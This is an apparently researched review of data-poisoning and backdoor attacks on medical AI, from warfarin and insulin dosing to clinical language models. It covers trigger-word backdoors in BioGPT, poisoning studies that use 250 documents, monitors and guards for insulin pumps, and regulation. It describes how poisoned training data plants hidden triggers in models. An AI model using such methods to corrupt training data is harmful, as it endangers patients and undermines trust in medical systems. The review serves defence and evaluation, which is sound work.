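TRIM undid most of the damage, though less than Jagielski and colleagues first reported. Because of a bug in their program, they had originally reported an error within 1% of a clean model's. In their corrected version, attacks on the three datasets still raised the mean squared error by a median of 6.1% with TRIM, and a fifth of the attacks raised it by more than 27.2%.

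*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tested a smaller attack on the warfarin data by a less informed attacker, who had only a substitute dataset and didn't know what kind of model the developers would use. False records made up 2% of the total. The real dataset came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average, so a single dishonest contributor could have added roughly that many false records.

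The table shows three of the seven models tested. The last column gives the change in the number of patients whose recommended dose was within 20% of the dose they needed.

| Model | Average error, clean data (mg/week) | With 2% false records | With false records and a defence | Change in acceptable doses, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | −22% |
| Neural network | 10.1 | 12.3 | 9.9 | −11% |
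| Huber regression | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 | +1% |

The defence was a version of TRIM that doesn't require the number of false records as an input. It tries several values for the share of false records and stops when dropping more records hardly improves the fit.

Huber regression, which gives less weight to records that fit badly, barely needed the defence against the 2% attack. That attack paired an ordinary patient's details with a dose near the opposite end of the allowed range, so its records stood out. But Huber regression often did worse than no defence at all against the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, whose false records blended in with the genuine ones. A defence that works against one attack may therefore fail against another, even on the same patients.

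Both groups compared recommended doses with the doses in a file, and neither measured bleeding or clots. In practice, a doctor who prescribes warfarin orders regular blood tests to see how quickly the patient's blood clots, and corrects the dose. Those tests would probably expose many bad recommendations, though perhaps only after the patient had taken the wrong dose for some days.

### Backdoors in hospital records, medical text and brain signals

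In 2021, researchers put a backdoor into models that predict from hospital records whether a patient will die. They altered less than 5% of the records, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average. The accuracy checks that Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed could miss such a backdoor.

The attacker would have to falsify a later patient's measurements or record entries to trigger the backdoor in a hospital. A mortality prediction also doesn't deliver treatment. It might affect who gets an intensive-care bed, but the staff who decide that can also see the patient.

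Language models that answer medical questions are another target. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an attack on BioGPT, an open-source language model trained on biomedical text, using breast cancer as the test case. The attacker, who needs no access to the model's parameters, adds a trigger word to the training text so that the model gives a chosen false answer whenever the word appears. The researchers also tried editing the parameters directly.

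Researchers have studied brain-computer interfaces much less. Bagley and colleagues date the first paper on their security to about fifteen years ago, and say that much of the work since has concerned EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes, usually on the scalp. Software that turns EEG into commands is a classifier, so an attacker could in principle use a backdoor to make it read a chosen pattern as a chosen command. The consequences would depend on what the command does, and could range from a wrong letter in a spelling program to an injury from a wrong turn in a powered wheelchair.

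### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) claim that an attacker can compromise a healthcare AI system with as few as 100 to 500 altered samples, regardless of the size of the training set, and typically succeed at least 60% of the time. In their opening example, an insider adds about 250 altered images to a training set of a million (0.025%), and a radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

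If this were also true of insulin dosing, any user of a dose adviser that retrains on its users' records could supply enough false readings. A glucose sensor produces 500 readings in less than two days.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and constructed eight hypothetical scenarios, which they label as projections. They did no experiments, and none of the scenarios involves a device that delivers a drug. For the figure of 100 to 500, they cite five papers, three about language models and two about backdoors in neural networks.

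The idea that dataset size makes no difference comes mainly from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of the standard design were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

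Larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the extra model size might have cancelled out the effect of the extra data. Souly and colleagues checked this by training their two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the results were similar. They also found that the number of altered examples mattered more than their share when they gave a finished language model further training. This is strong evidence about backdoors in language models, but it has some limits even there. A second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, grew weaker when training continued on clean text.

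In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues used between 20 and 400 false examples to make language models treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all the negative texts that mentioned him. The researchers trained on ten datasets with about 500 examples each, so 100 false examples were about 2% of the total. Because the training set stayed that size, the experiment can't show whether the attack's success depended on the number of false examples or their share of the data.

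A third paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), is about language models that learn from people's ratings of their answers. The table compares the medical uses that Abtahi and colleagues list with the papers they cite for those uses.

| Medical use | Altered samples, according to Abtahi and colleagues | Subject of the cited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | Sentiment and toxicity in everyday text |
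| Language models for clinical decisions | 100–250 | Language models trained on human feedback |
| Convolutional networks that read medical images | 100–500 | Backdoors in neural networks, published in 2019 |
| Vision transformers that read medical images | 200–400 | Backdoors in neural networks, published in 2018 |
| Agents that schedule hospital work | 150–300 | Backdoors in reinforcement learning, published in 2024 |

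Some of these citations don't support the figures beside them. The first row cites Wan and colleagues for models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, but Souly and colleagues tested that range. Neither group tested a clinical task. The 2018 paper can't have tested vision transformers, which date from 2020. For the convolutional networks, Abtahi and colleagues say the evidence comes from standard image benchmarks and "some medical imaging datasets".

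None of the five papers is about glucose or drug doses. The work in the last row is the closest to a controller, since it involves a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses actions. However, Abtahi and colleagues say the evidence comes from simulated environments in which the attacker manipulated rewards.

### Number or share in a dosing model

In a backdoor attack, the number of altered samples could matter more than their share of the training data because no genuine sample contradicts them, as with the stickers on stop signs. Abtahi and colleagues explain the effect by counting exposures. If a model goes through its training data three to five times, 250 altered samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But this count leaves out the genuine records, which may counteract the altered ones in a dosing model.

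Suppose a model learns how much insulin to recommend per 10 grams of carbohydrate. In $n$ genuine records the dose is 1 unit, and in $m$ false records, for meals of the same sizes, it is 2 units. A least-squares fit gives

$$\frac{n \cdot 1 + m \cdot 2}{n + m} = 1 + \frac{m}{n+m}.$$

The error is simply the share of records that are false. With 250 false records, it shrinks as the training set grows.

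Suppose the model also has an input for a medicine that has no effect on insulin needs, and only 50 of the genuine records include it. An attacker adds 250 false records that all list the medicine, each with a dose 3 units too high. The model learns to add $250 \times 3 / 300 = 2.5$ units for anyone who takes it. The other genuine records don't affect this figure because they don't include the medicine.

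| Genuine records | Error when false records concern ordinary meals | Extra insulin when they concern the rare medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 2.5 units |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2.5 units |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 units |

In both cases, the effect of the false records depends on how many genuine records contradict them. Nearly all genuine records contradict false ones about an ordinary meal, so a large dataset protects the model. Only a few contradict false records about a rare medicine, and possibly none contradict those containing an artificial trigger. The fixed-number claim is therefore plausible for a backdoor in a neural network that predicts glucose, but wrong for an attack that tries to make a simple dosing model recommend too much insulin to everyone. Attacks on patients with unusual needs fall between these two, because few genuine records resemble those patients' records.

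It is also unclear what would count as a sample. Souly and colleagues' altered documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000. A glucose reading is one number, and 250 readings cover less than a day. Developers often train glucose predictors on overlapping stretches of data, such as two hours of readings and the value half an hour later. One day contains about 260 such stretches. But if a sample is one person's whole record, 250 samples would be more than the REPLACE-BG dataset, which covers 226 adults. Depending on the definition, an attack using 250 samples could take one user a day or require falsifying a whole clinical study.

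The warfarin experiments can't answer the question. Jagielski and colleagues trained on a third of their 1,400 records, so their 20% attack needed only about 100 false records. That is within the range of 100 to 500, but only because the training set had fewer than 500 genuine records.

### Run-time tests on learned glucose models

No one seems to have published an experiment, including in 2025 and 2026, that poisoned the training data of a glucose predictor or a closed-loop insulin controller. The closest recent work gives false readings to models that are already trained.

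*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) describes an attack on a phone app that receives readings from a glucose sensor and predicts future glucose levels. The attacker raises the readings so that the app predicts high glucose when the patient's glucose is really normal or low. A patient who trusted the app could take insulin they didn't need. Manufacturers often keep their prediction algorithms secret, so the researchers used a published neural network. They trained one version for each patient on that patient's data, and another on all the patients' data combined.

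Comparing the shared and personal models would be a useful test of poisoning. If someone falsified one patient's training records, the other patients' records would dilute the effect in the shared model but not in the personal one. A week of false readings is about 2% of a year of data from one patient, but about 0.02% of a year of data from 100 patients.

In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2024), Chang, Krish and Rahmati tested RL4BG, a research program that uses reinforcement learning to control glucose automatically. They tried two kinds of sensor malfunction, a worst-case failure and a subtle, prolonged error, either of which could be an accident or an attack. They concluded that the controller may be vulnerable to abnormal readings in safety-critical situations. An updated version, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), states this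 conclusion more firmly.

The 1 mg/dL errors that harmed simulated patients in Niu and Lam's review also came from a run-time attack. Glucose sensors are often wrong by much more than that in ordinary use, so the harm presumably occurred because the attacker chose each error to exploit the controller's weaknesses, which random errors would rarely exploit.

These tests measure how sensitive a finished controller is to its inputs, which is a different property from how easily someone could have changed what it learned. Suppose a controller gives $K$ units of insulin for each mg/dL by which glucose exceeds the target, and that it learned $K$ from data. If glucose is $g$ above the target, the dose is $u = Kg$, and for small errors

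$$\Delta u \approx K\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta K.$$

A false reading acts through the first term by changing $g$, while poisoned training data act through the second by changing $K$. A controller with a large $K$ reacts strongly to a false reading, but an attacker might be almost unable to shift $K$ if the controller learned it from a million good records. A controller that reacts mildly to false readings could still be easy to poison if it learned from two weeks of one person's data.

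To poison a controller that learned in a simulator, an attacker would have to alter the simulated patients, the reward, or the records engineers used to build the simulator, whereas a run-time attacker needs no access to any of these.

Sensitivity could still be a warning sign, because if tiny changes in the readings produce large changes in the dose, a small change in what the network has learned might do the same. Chang and colleagues recommend training such controllers to withstand hostile readings, which engineers can do by including disturbed readings in the training. That should reduce the effect of false readings at run time, but it wouldn't help if someone had also falsified the training records.

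### Prediction, advice and automatic dosing

There is fairly strong evidence that tampered training data can corrupt medical prediction models. Several groups have done this with different kinds of models, and the mortality experiment shows that an attacker can choose which patients get the wrong prediction. However, these experiments used stored datasets, and the researchers generally assumed that an attacker could change the training records. They therefore provide much less evidence about whether a hospital's own checks would have caught the false records.

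Researchers have shown that false records can make advisory systems recommend bad doses, but not that anyone would follow that advice. The most realistic result is probably the 2% attack on warfarin dosing, because one contributor could have supplied the false records and many of the resulting doses would still look ordinary. We don't yet know whether a doctor would notice the bad doses. A fair test would mix a few poisoned recommendations with good ones and ask doctors to review them all, without treating any patients.

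Nobody appears to have shown, even in simulation, that poisoned training data can make a closed-loop insulin system deliver a dangerous dose. A method for testing this exists, since the experiments on cruise control and apartment heating ran poisoned controllers in a simulated loop. Insulin controllers need the same test because errors on a stored dataset don't translate directly into errors in a loop. A controller that gives slightly too much insulin will detect the fall in glucose and may give less at the next step, which could hide the fault or make it harmless. It could also react too late, since a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

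Researchers already have the materials for such an experiment. They could train the same controller on clean and altered records, run both versions on the same simulated patients for several weeks, and compare how long glucose stays below 54 mg/dL. They should also vary the size of the training set, first with the number of altered records fixed and then with their share fixed. If 250 altered records did as much harm among 100,000 genuine ones as among 1,000, that would be the first evidence from a dosing system for the fixed-number claim.

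## From a wrong insulin dose to injury, and the safeguards in between

Suppose tampered training records cause a dosing model to overestimate glucose after dinner. A user's glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL, but the model predicts a rise to 250. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110, so the right dose is 0.8 units, but the pump gives 2.8. By this arithmetic, the extra 2 units lower glucose from the target to 10 mg/dL, which would be fatal.

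The outcome of a wrong insulin dose depends on how soon the pump or the user reacts, and on how much insulin is already under the skin by then.

### Why too much insulin is more dangerous than too little

Injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully. If each dose acted evenly over those six hours, the extra insulin would lower glucose by only about 17 mg/dL in the first hour after the wrong dose, which looks like ordinary variation.

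If the pump detects at this point that the predicted rise hasn't come, it can stop the background insulin, which for this person is 1 unit an hour. Stopping it for two hours offsets the extra 2 units, but only gradually, because the withheld insulin would also have taken six hours to act. Glucose reaches its lowest point, about 77 mg/dL, six hours after the dose, and the user might never know that anything went wrong.

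If the pump delivers an extra 6 units, stopping it isn't enough to prevent low glucose. Even if it stops after an hour and stays off, the background insulin it withholds offsets only about 2 of the 6 units by the sixth hour. The other 4 would lower glucose by nearly 200 mg/dL, more than the user's starting level of 150. Unlike a car, which can brake after a wrong command, a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

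The usual remedy is to eat sugar. If a unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, the extra 6 units require 60 grams. The person has to be awake and able to swallow, which becomes harder as glucose falls because the brain runs short of fuel. Severe low glucose can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death. According to *GlucOS*, too much insulin can kill within hours, whereas too little takes days.

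Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which over years damages the kidneys, heart and blood vessels. A severe shortage is dangerous much sooner, because the body burns fat instead of glucose and acids build up in the blood. The user or the pump can usually correct an underdose in time by giving more insulin. A poisoned model that underdosed everyone slightly might never cause an emergency, which would make it hard to find.

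Small overdoses are often harmless too. In the earlier example, altered records made one unit of insulin appear to lower glucose by 40 mg/dL instead of 50, so the controller gave 2.5 units where 2 were needed. The extra half unit leaves the user at 85 mg/dL instead of 110, still within the normal target range. The same mistake matters more when glucose is high. To bring it down from 300 to 110, the controller would give 4.75 units, and glucose would fall to about 62 mg/dL.

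### Fixed limits and low-glucose suspension

Insulin pumps have preset limits on dose size and delivery rate. Some systems, such as the MiniMed 780G, also suspend insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. These simple safeguards work even when no one knows why the controller went wrong.

However, a dose limit has to allow the largest dose the user might need. Someone who needs 10 units for a 100-gram meal can't use a pump limited to 5 units, but the same 10 units delivered at 3 a.m. without food would lower glucose by 500 mg/dL. The limit is also a stored setting, and Niu and Lam cite work in which an attacker could change a device's maximum dose.

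Suspension of insulin delivery comes late when the overdose is large. In the example with 6 extra units, glucose reaches 70 mg/dL after about 85 minutes, when more than 5 units have yet to act. Suspension also relies on the sensor, so falsely high readings could prevent it.

In *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns*, Levy-Loboda and colleagues (2022) studied doses that would pass general limits but harm a particular patient. They collected 225,780 log entries from the pumps and glucose sensors of 13 adults and 34 children at two clinics of an Israeli hospital, and used them to build a model that predicted a patient's glucose after a given dose with nearly 90% accuracy. An attacker with such a model could choose doses that look ordinary for most people but are wrong for that patient at that time. Niu and Lam take this as evidence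 that a defence has to recognise abnormal patterns as well as check thresholds.

The attack changes doses at run time, not the training data. But a controller trained on altered records could produce the same kind of dose even if no one targeted that patient, because a dose that is right on average can be wrong for someone unusually sensitive to insulin.

The researchers also trained programs to detect such doses from patterns in the logs. These detectors scored more than 25% higher on overdoses than on underdoses, using a standard measure of how well a detector separates attacks from normal records. Detection was harder in children than in adults. Separate models for adults and children worked best for overdoses, while a single model trained on everyone worked best for underdoses. No patient received a manipulated dose, so the glucose values in the attack records came from the prediction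 model. Real patients might have responded differently, which could have made the detectors perform better or worse.

### A simple controller beside the learned one

In *GlucOS*, researchers at the University of California, Davis describe a system that lets the user choose any dosing model, including a neural network, and limits how much insulin that model can give. The system enforces this limit at run time and needs no information about how the model works or who trained it.

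The idea comes from a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the physical system, and a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over before the system reaches a state from which it couldn't recover. With insulin, a guard that reacted only to dangerous glucose readings would often act too late, so the Davis guard also tracks the doses.

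The account rests on the observation that all correct dosing algorithms give about the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food largely determines how much a person needs. They differ in timing. A good predictive model gives some of the insulin early, before glucose rises, while a simple reactive controller waits until the sensor shows the rise. The guard lets the learned model run ahead of the simple controller, but only by a limited amount:

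1. A new glucose reading arrives about every five minutes, and both controllers calculate a delivery rate from it.
2. The guard adds up how much more insulin the learned model has given over the past three hours than the simple controller would have.
3. If this lead is below the limit, the pump follows the learned model. Otherwise, the guard reduces the dose to keep the lead within the limit.

The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin. People need this insulin even when they don't eat, because the body keeps releasing glucose. If the learned model wrongly expects a meal, the body's own glucose should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

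For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the limit is 3 units. Suppose a faulty model sets the dose at 10 units an hour. In the first half hour, the simple controller would give 0.5 units. The pump delivers that plus the learned model's full allowance of 3 units, for a total of 3.5. The simple controller then sets its dose to zero because that insulin is still active, so the pump delivers nothing for the rest of the three hours. Over the three hours, the user gets 3.5 units instead of 30, which is 0.5 more than they needed.

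Timing still matters. Taking 3 units at once and then none for three hours would leave glucose up to about 38 mg/dL lower than steady delivery would, by the same rough calculation as before. That could put someone at 82 instead of 120, or at 62 instead of 100. The dip would probably be deeper, because real insulin acts more strongly in the early hours.

### Tests on simulated patients and one user

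The researchers tested the guard on 21 simulated patients. The simple controller was a PID controller, and the learned one was a neural network based on published work. The table shows the average time in range when nobody interfered with the model.

| Age group | Learned model alone | Learned model with guard | Simple controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 86.6% | 85.4% | 77.3% |
| Adolescents | 85.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
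| Adults | 93.5% | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The guard reduced a sound model's performance by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or about 23 minutes a day. Among adolescents, however, it removed nearly all the benefit of the learned model.

The researchers then multiplied the learned model's doses by ten. Without the guard, average time in range fell from 88.44% to 0%, and the simulated patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL. With the guard, time in range was 78.22%, above the recommended 70% but below the 82.48% that the simple controller averaged alone, so the malicious model still did some damage. The guarded patients were out of range for about five hours a day, and time in range doesn't show how much of that they spent with low glucose.

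In a separate test, the model gave a tenth of the required insulin. The three simulated patients shown had high glucose most of the time without the guard, but spent more than 70% of the time in range with it.

One person, whom the researchers call Bob, has used the whole system since November 2023. The simple controller chose the doses for about two months before the neural network took over. In the neural network's first full week, Bob's time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% before, and his time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. The two controllers agreed 33.0% of the time. For the rest, the pump followed the neural network (39.9% of the total time) or the simple controller (27.1%), so the guard intervened often even though nobody had tampered with the model.

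This is encouraging, but it covers one week for one person who already had excellent control. By July 2025, Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model.

The guard also has to be correct. Its central dosing code is 25 lines long, compared with 1,192 for the similar function in OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system. The researchers checked the critical functions with a program-proving tool and found nine bugs, none of them in the core algorithms. Seven involved invalid settings, such as a negative dose. They had to translate the code into the tool's language by hand, so the proof applies to the running app only if the translation is accurate.

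### When the body changes

The simple controller needs an estimate of how strongly insulin affects the user, which can change within minutes. If someone becomes twice as sensitive to insulin while jogging, a dose that normally lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL lowers it by 100. The increased sensitivity can last for several hours after aerobic exercise, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing*. An evening run can therefore make an otherwise tolerable overdose dangerous overnight.

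*GlucOS* describes a second check for such changes, called a biological invariant. Every five minutes, the system compares how far glucose fell over the past half hour with the fall expected from the insulin delivered. If glucose fell over 30 mg/dL more than expected (for example, 55 instead of 20), the pump stops. Delivery resumes if the readings return to normal within two hours. Otherwise, the system alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

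Over 90 days, this check tripped 9.0% of the time for Bob. The mismatch lasted at least half an hour on 49 occasions, but never longer than 65 minutes, so the system never reached the two-hour limit. The researchers reviewed one week by hand and found that exercise had caused all five episodes.

A check that trips so often can protect the user, but it is a poor alarm for tampering because exercise would explain most of the alerts. The researchers didn't test it in simulation because existing simulators don't let a patient's physiology change. They also warn that stopping insulin can itself be dangerous if glucose is high and little insulin is active.

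### Errors the guard might not stop

The researchers tested only attacks that cause gross dosing errors, because these have the worst consequences, but they acknowledge that subtler attacks are possible. A model that gives ten times the right dose uses up its allowance almost at once, but one that gives slightly too much might stay within it indefinitely, so the guard would never act. The simple controller would partly compensate by calling for less insulin, but nobody has measured how much harm would remain.

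They also assumed that the sensor and the pump were free of attacks. If a sensor reads 250 when glucose is really 120, both controllers command too much insulin, and the learned model appears to have no advantage. The second check might not help either, since it relies on the same sensor. Chang and colleagues tested a research controller and showed how vulnerable such a system can be to bad readings.

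The researchers made the malicious model by multiplying an ordinary model's output by ten, rather than by training a model on altered data. For errors of that size the difference hardly matters, because the guard limits the dose whatever the cause. But the experiment doesn't show what kind of error poisoned data would produce, which could be a small bias at every meal or a large error only after certain dinners. An earlier version of *GlucOS* considers hidden attack logic in a model, and suggests that someone could influence its doses by serving the user food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate. An attacker could trigger a backdoor in an insulin system this way without touching the sensor.

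Tampered logs could also corrupt the guard's settings. If a manufacturer used them to estimate a user's background insulin need and got 1.5 units an hour instead of 1, the three-hour allowance would be 4.5 units instead of 3. The simple controller would probably give too much insulin as well. A clinician can prevent this by setting the background rate from a source outside the suspect data.

Finally, the guard has to control what reaches the pump. The researchers added a check between the pump and its driver, the software that turns a command such as "deliver 2 units" into signals for the pump. A faulty driver could send the same dose twice. To test the check, they attached a pump to a stuffed animal and made the driver add, drop and change commands. The check detected every manipulation.

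### Monitors that learn

A learned monitor can take account of the user's current state instead of applying the same limits to everyone. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) built one that predicts glucose levels. During training, they penalised predictions that broke known rules, such as how fast glucose can plausibly change. If the monitor predicts that glucose will leave the safe range, it plans a path back to the target range and changes the doses to follow it.

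This avoids a weakness of stopping the pump, which prevents further overdosing but leaves the user without insulin. The monitor prevented 92.8% of hazards in simulated faults and attacks on the controller, compared with 50.9% for a rules-only method and 52.7% for a data-only one.

Zhou and colleagues assumed that the sensor readings reaching the monitor were trustworthy and that nobody could tamper with the monitor, which they would place inside the pump. They also assumed that each fault occurred once and lasted for a limited time. A controller trained on altered records would instead remain faulty until someone replaced it, so the 92.8% figure may not apply.

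Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested monitors on controllers that went wrong without any tampering. They trained dosing policies with eight reinforcement-learning methods, using a single simulated patient for each age group and type of diabetes, and then tested them on nine others. With seven of the methods, time in range fell from 83–89% on the training patients to 74–78% on the new ones. The eighth did badly on both. Someone who deleted most patients' records from a training set might cause a similar failure.

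Their learned monitor, or shield, predicts glucose for two hours after each candidate dose and discourages doses predicted to take glucose too low or too high. For one of the better policies, the shield increased time in range by 8 percentage points in type 1 diabetes and by 14 in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Among simulated patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three of the eight methods, although time in range rose slightly.

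A shield with fixed rules, modelled on low-glucose suspension, often did worse than no shield. Its large corrections for high glucose overshot and caused low glucose. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again. This is weak evidence against suspension in real pumps, because a pump that only stops insulin would not give those corrections. The policies in this study also recommended individual doses and meals, while background insulin stayed fixed.

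The fixed rules sometimes outperformed the learned shield when the policy was very bad. The learned shield works by changing the probabilities of the policy's own suggestions, so it can't help much if nearly all of them are poor. Fixed rules can override those suggestions, which is necessary when a controller has been badly poisoned.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee against low glucose, which shows how the shield depends on its data. The shield discourages any dose that it predicts will take glucose below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the usual threshold of 70. If, say, its predictions have a 95% probability of being at most 10 mg/dL too high, then a dose it permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. The average error in the simulator was under 3 mg/dL, so the margin looks large enough.

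Now suppose the manufacturer trained the controller and the monitor on the same altered records, and both learned that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL when the true figure is 50. The controller gives 4.75 units to bring glucose down from 300 mg/dL. The monitor has the same error, so it predicts 110 and permits the dose, but glucose falls to about 62. A simple controller with settings from an independent source would be more useful here, though less accurate on an ordinary day.

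Training the monitor on separate data would help, but such data may be scarce. Ngabonziza and colleagues built personal detectors for meals that users had not reported to the pump. They had enough data to do this for five people, each with 7 to 18 recorded snacks. For the person with 7, one false record would have been a seventh of the examples.

### People as the last safeguard

People with type 1 diabetes already watch their glucose and treat low readings themselves. Ngabonziza and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which automation reacts quickly but unclear situations still need human oversight. For example, a user knows about a run before dinner or an unfinished meal, which sensors may not have recorded.

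The Davis researchers tried to give users more time to act. Their phone app fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and sends an alert if the line will cross the low threshold within 15 minutes. Six students who already had ordinary sensor alarms used it for two months. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or by about 16 minutes a day, and all six improved. The study did not involve attacks on their equipment, and the result is only suggestive because there were just six participants and they knew they were in a study.

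The students wanted control over the alerts, and five of them changed the settings. One participant lost all alerts on a canoeing trip because the alert app got its data over the internet. The researchers then moved the alerts into the core app, which communicates directly with the sensor.

Supervision is weakest during sleep, when a user depends on alarms. Niu and Lam note that false readings can keep an alarm from sounding, and that a user who can't see the sensor's reading has trouble noticing that the controller received a different one.

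Even a timely alert may not be enough. Suppose the pump gives the 6 extra units at bedtime. The alert sounds about 70 minutes later, when glucose is 84 mg/dL and still falling, with about 5.5 units yet to act. The user wakes, eats 15 grams of sugar, which offsets 1.5 units, and goes back to sleep with about 4 units yet to act. Suspending the background insulin would offset some of those 4 units over the next few hours. The user would probably still need to eat again, and whether they wake to do so depends on how often they have set the alert to repeat.

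## What regulators require of training data in medical devices

Regulators can make manufacturers show how they protected the training records before a device goes on sale, whereas run-time guards and attentive users deal with a bad dose after the controller has gone wrong. As of December 2026, no rule in force for medical device makers in the United States or the European Union names data poisoning. The FDA describes the threat in a draft. The EU has put it into law, but that part of the law won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have only general security duties.

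The table compares the main rules. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products before sale.

| Rule | Does it bind? | What the manufacturer shows | Data from suppliers | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Yes, for devices that can go online | Plan for fixing flaws, secure processes, list of software | Lists software, not datasets | Security updates |
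| Premarket cybersecurity guidance (US) | No | Threat model, risk assessment, security tests | Mainly software | Plans for updates |
| AI device guidance (US) | No, still a draft | Origin, labelling and storage of data; controls against poisoning | Yes, including pre-trained models | Monitoring plan, usually optional |
| Change control plan (US) | Optional, but the manufacturer must follow it once authorised | Planned changes, tests and limits | If the plan covers them | Yes |
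| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Yes | Safety, performance and protection against attack | Through general control of suppliers | Notified body approves changes that could affect safety |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 (EU) | From 2 August 2028 | Data management and measures against poisoning | Yes | Yes |

### United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 2023 to "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and list its software components. The list doesn't cover data, so a company that trained its model on a tampered public dataset could still submit a complete and accurate list. The duty to maintain secure processes extends to systems related to the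 device, which might include a training database, but the statute doesn't mention training data.

The FDA's 2023 premarket cybersecurity guidance, since revised, explains how to meet these duties. Manufacturers write their own threat models, which the FDA reviews. Niu and Lam point out that neither US nor EU guidance provides a formal, independent assessment of whether a device could withstand an attack. The nonprofit Diabetes Technology Society has written a standard, DTSec, for such assessments of connected diabetes devices, but it is separate from the regulators' rules. Kulothungan and colleagues found that the usual threat catalogues omit data poisoning. A manufacturer who relies on one could therefore complete the paperwork without considering the training records.

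In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA describes data poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data, and warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training. It suggests authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes to reveal altered files. It also suggests adversarial training, though this doesn't correct false records.

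Under the draft, manufacturers would describe who labelled the data, how they would correct wrong labels, and how they track each version of a dataset. Manufacturers who started from a pre-trained model would name the dataset it was trained on and explain how they obtained the model.

The draft's minimum security tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing, are less useful against tampered training data. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs to the software, and a poisoned model may handle these as well as a clean one does. Penetration testers try to break in, and they could find a way into the training database, but only if the manufacturer includes it in the test.

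To ensure quality, the FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the developers and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. These recommendations may also offer better protection against tampering, because an attacker would have to alter both sets to hide the damage.

The FDA marked the draft as non-binding and not for implementation. According to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, the agency gave the final version medium priority for fiscal 2026. The agency has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

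FDA reviewers haven't waited for the draft to be finalized. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning and data management. Some of the questions concerned products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. A manufacturer waiting for clearance has a strong reason to answer, whatever the draft's legal status.

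How much the FDA examines depends on the device's route to market. The iLet and many other devices went through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a 510(k), the FDA generally doesn't check compliance with the quality-system rules or require a plan for monitoring performance. It may require such a plan for a new type of device, and it can make one a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices.

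Manufacturers who use the 510(k) route must still follow the quality-system rules, which require them to validate their designs, control design changes and correct problems. Separate rules require them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A company could hardly claim to have met these duties if it knew its training data was corrupt, but it might believe it had met them if it never checked the data.

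The FDA also has non-binding guidance from 2023 on physiological closed-loop devices, such as automated insulin systems. It covers the finished system, including how the device handles sensor faults and when it should fall back to a safer mode. Testing these behaviors could expose a badly poisoned controller, but a manufacturer can do so without examining the training records.

A manufacturer that intends to retrain a model can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the company will make, how it will test them and what results are acceptable. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the company can then release covered updates without a new submission each time, provided it follows the plan exactly. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, and National Law Review's *FDA Final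 Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes a further version from August 2025.

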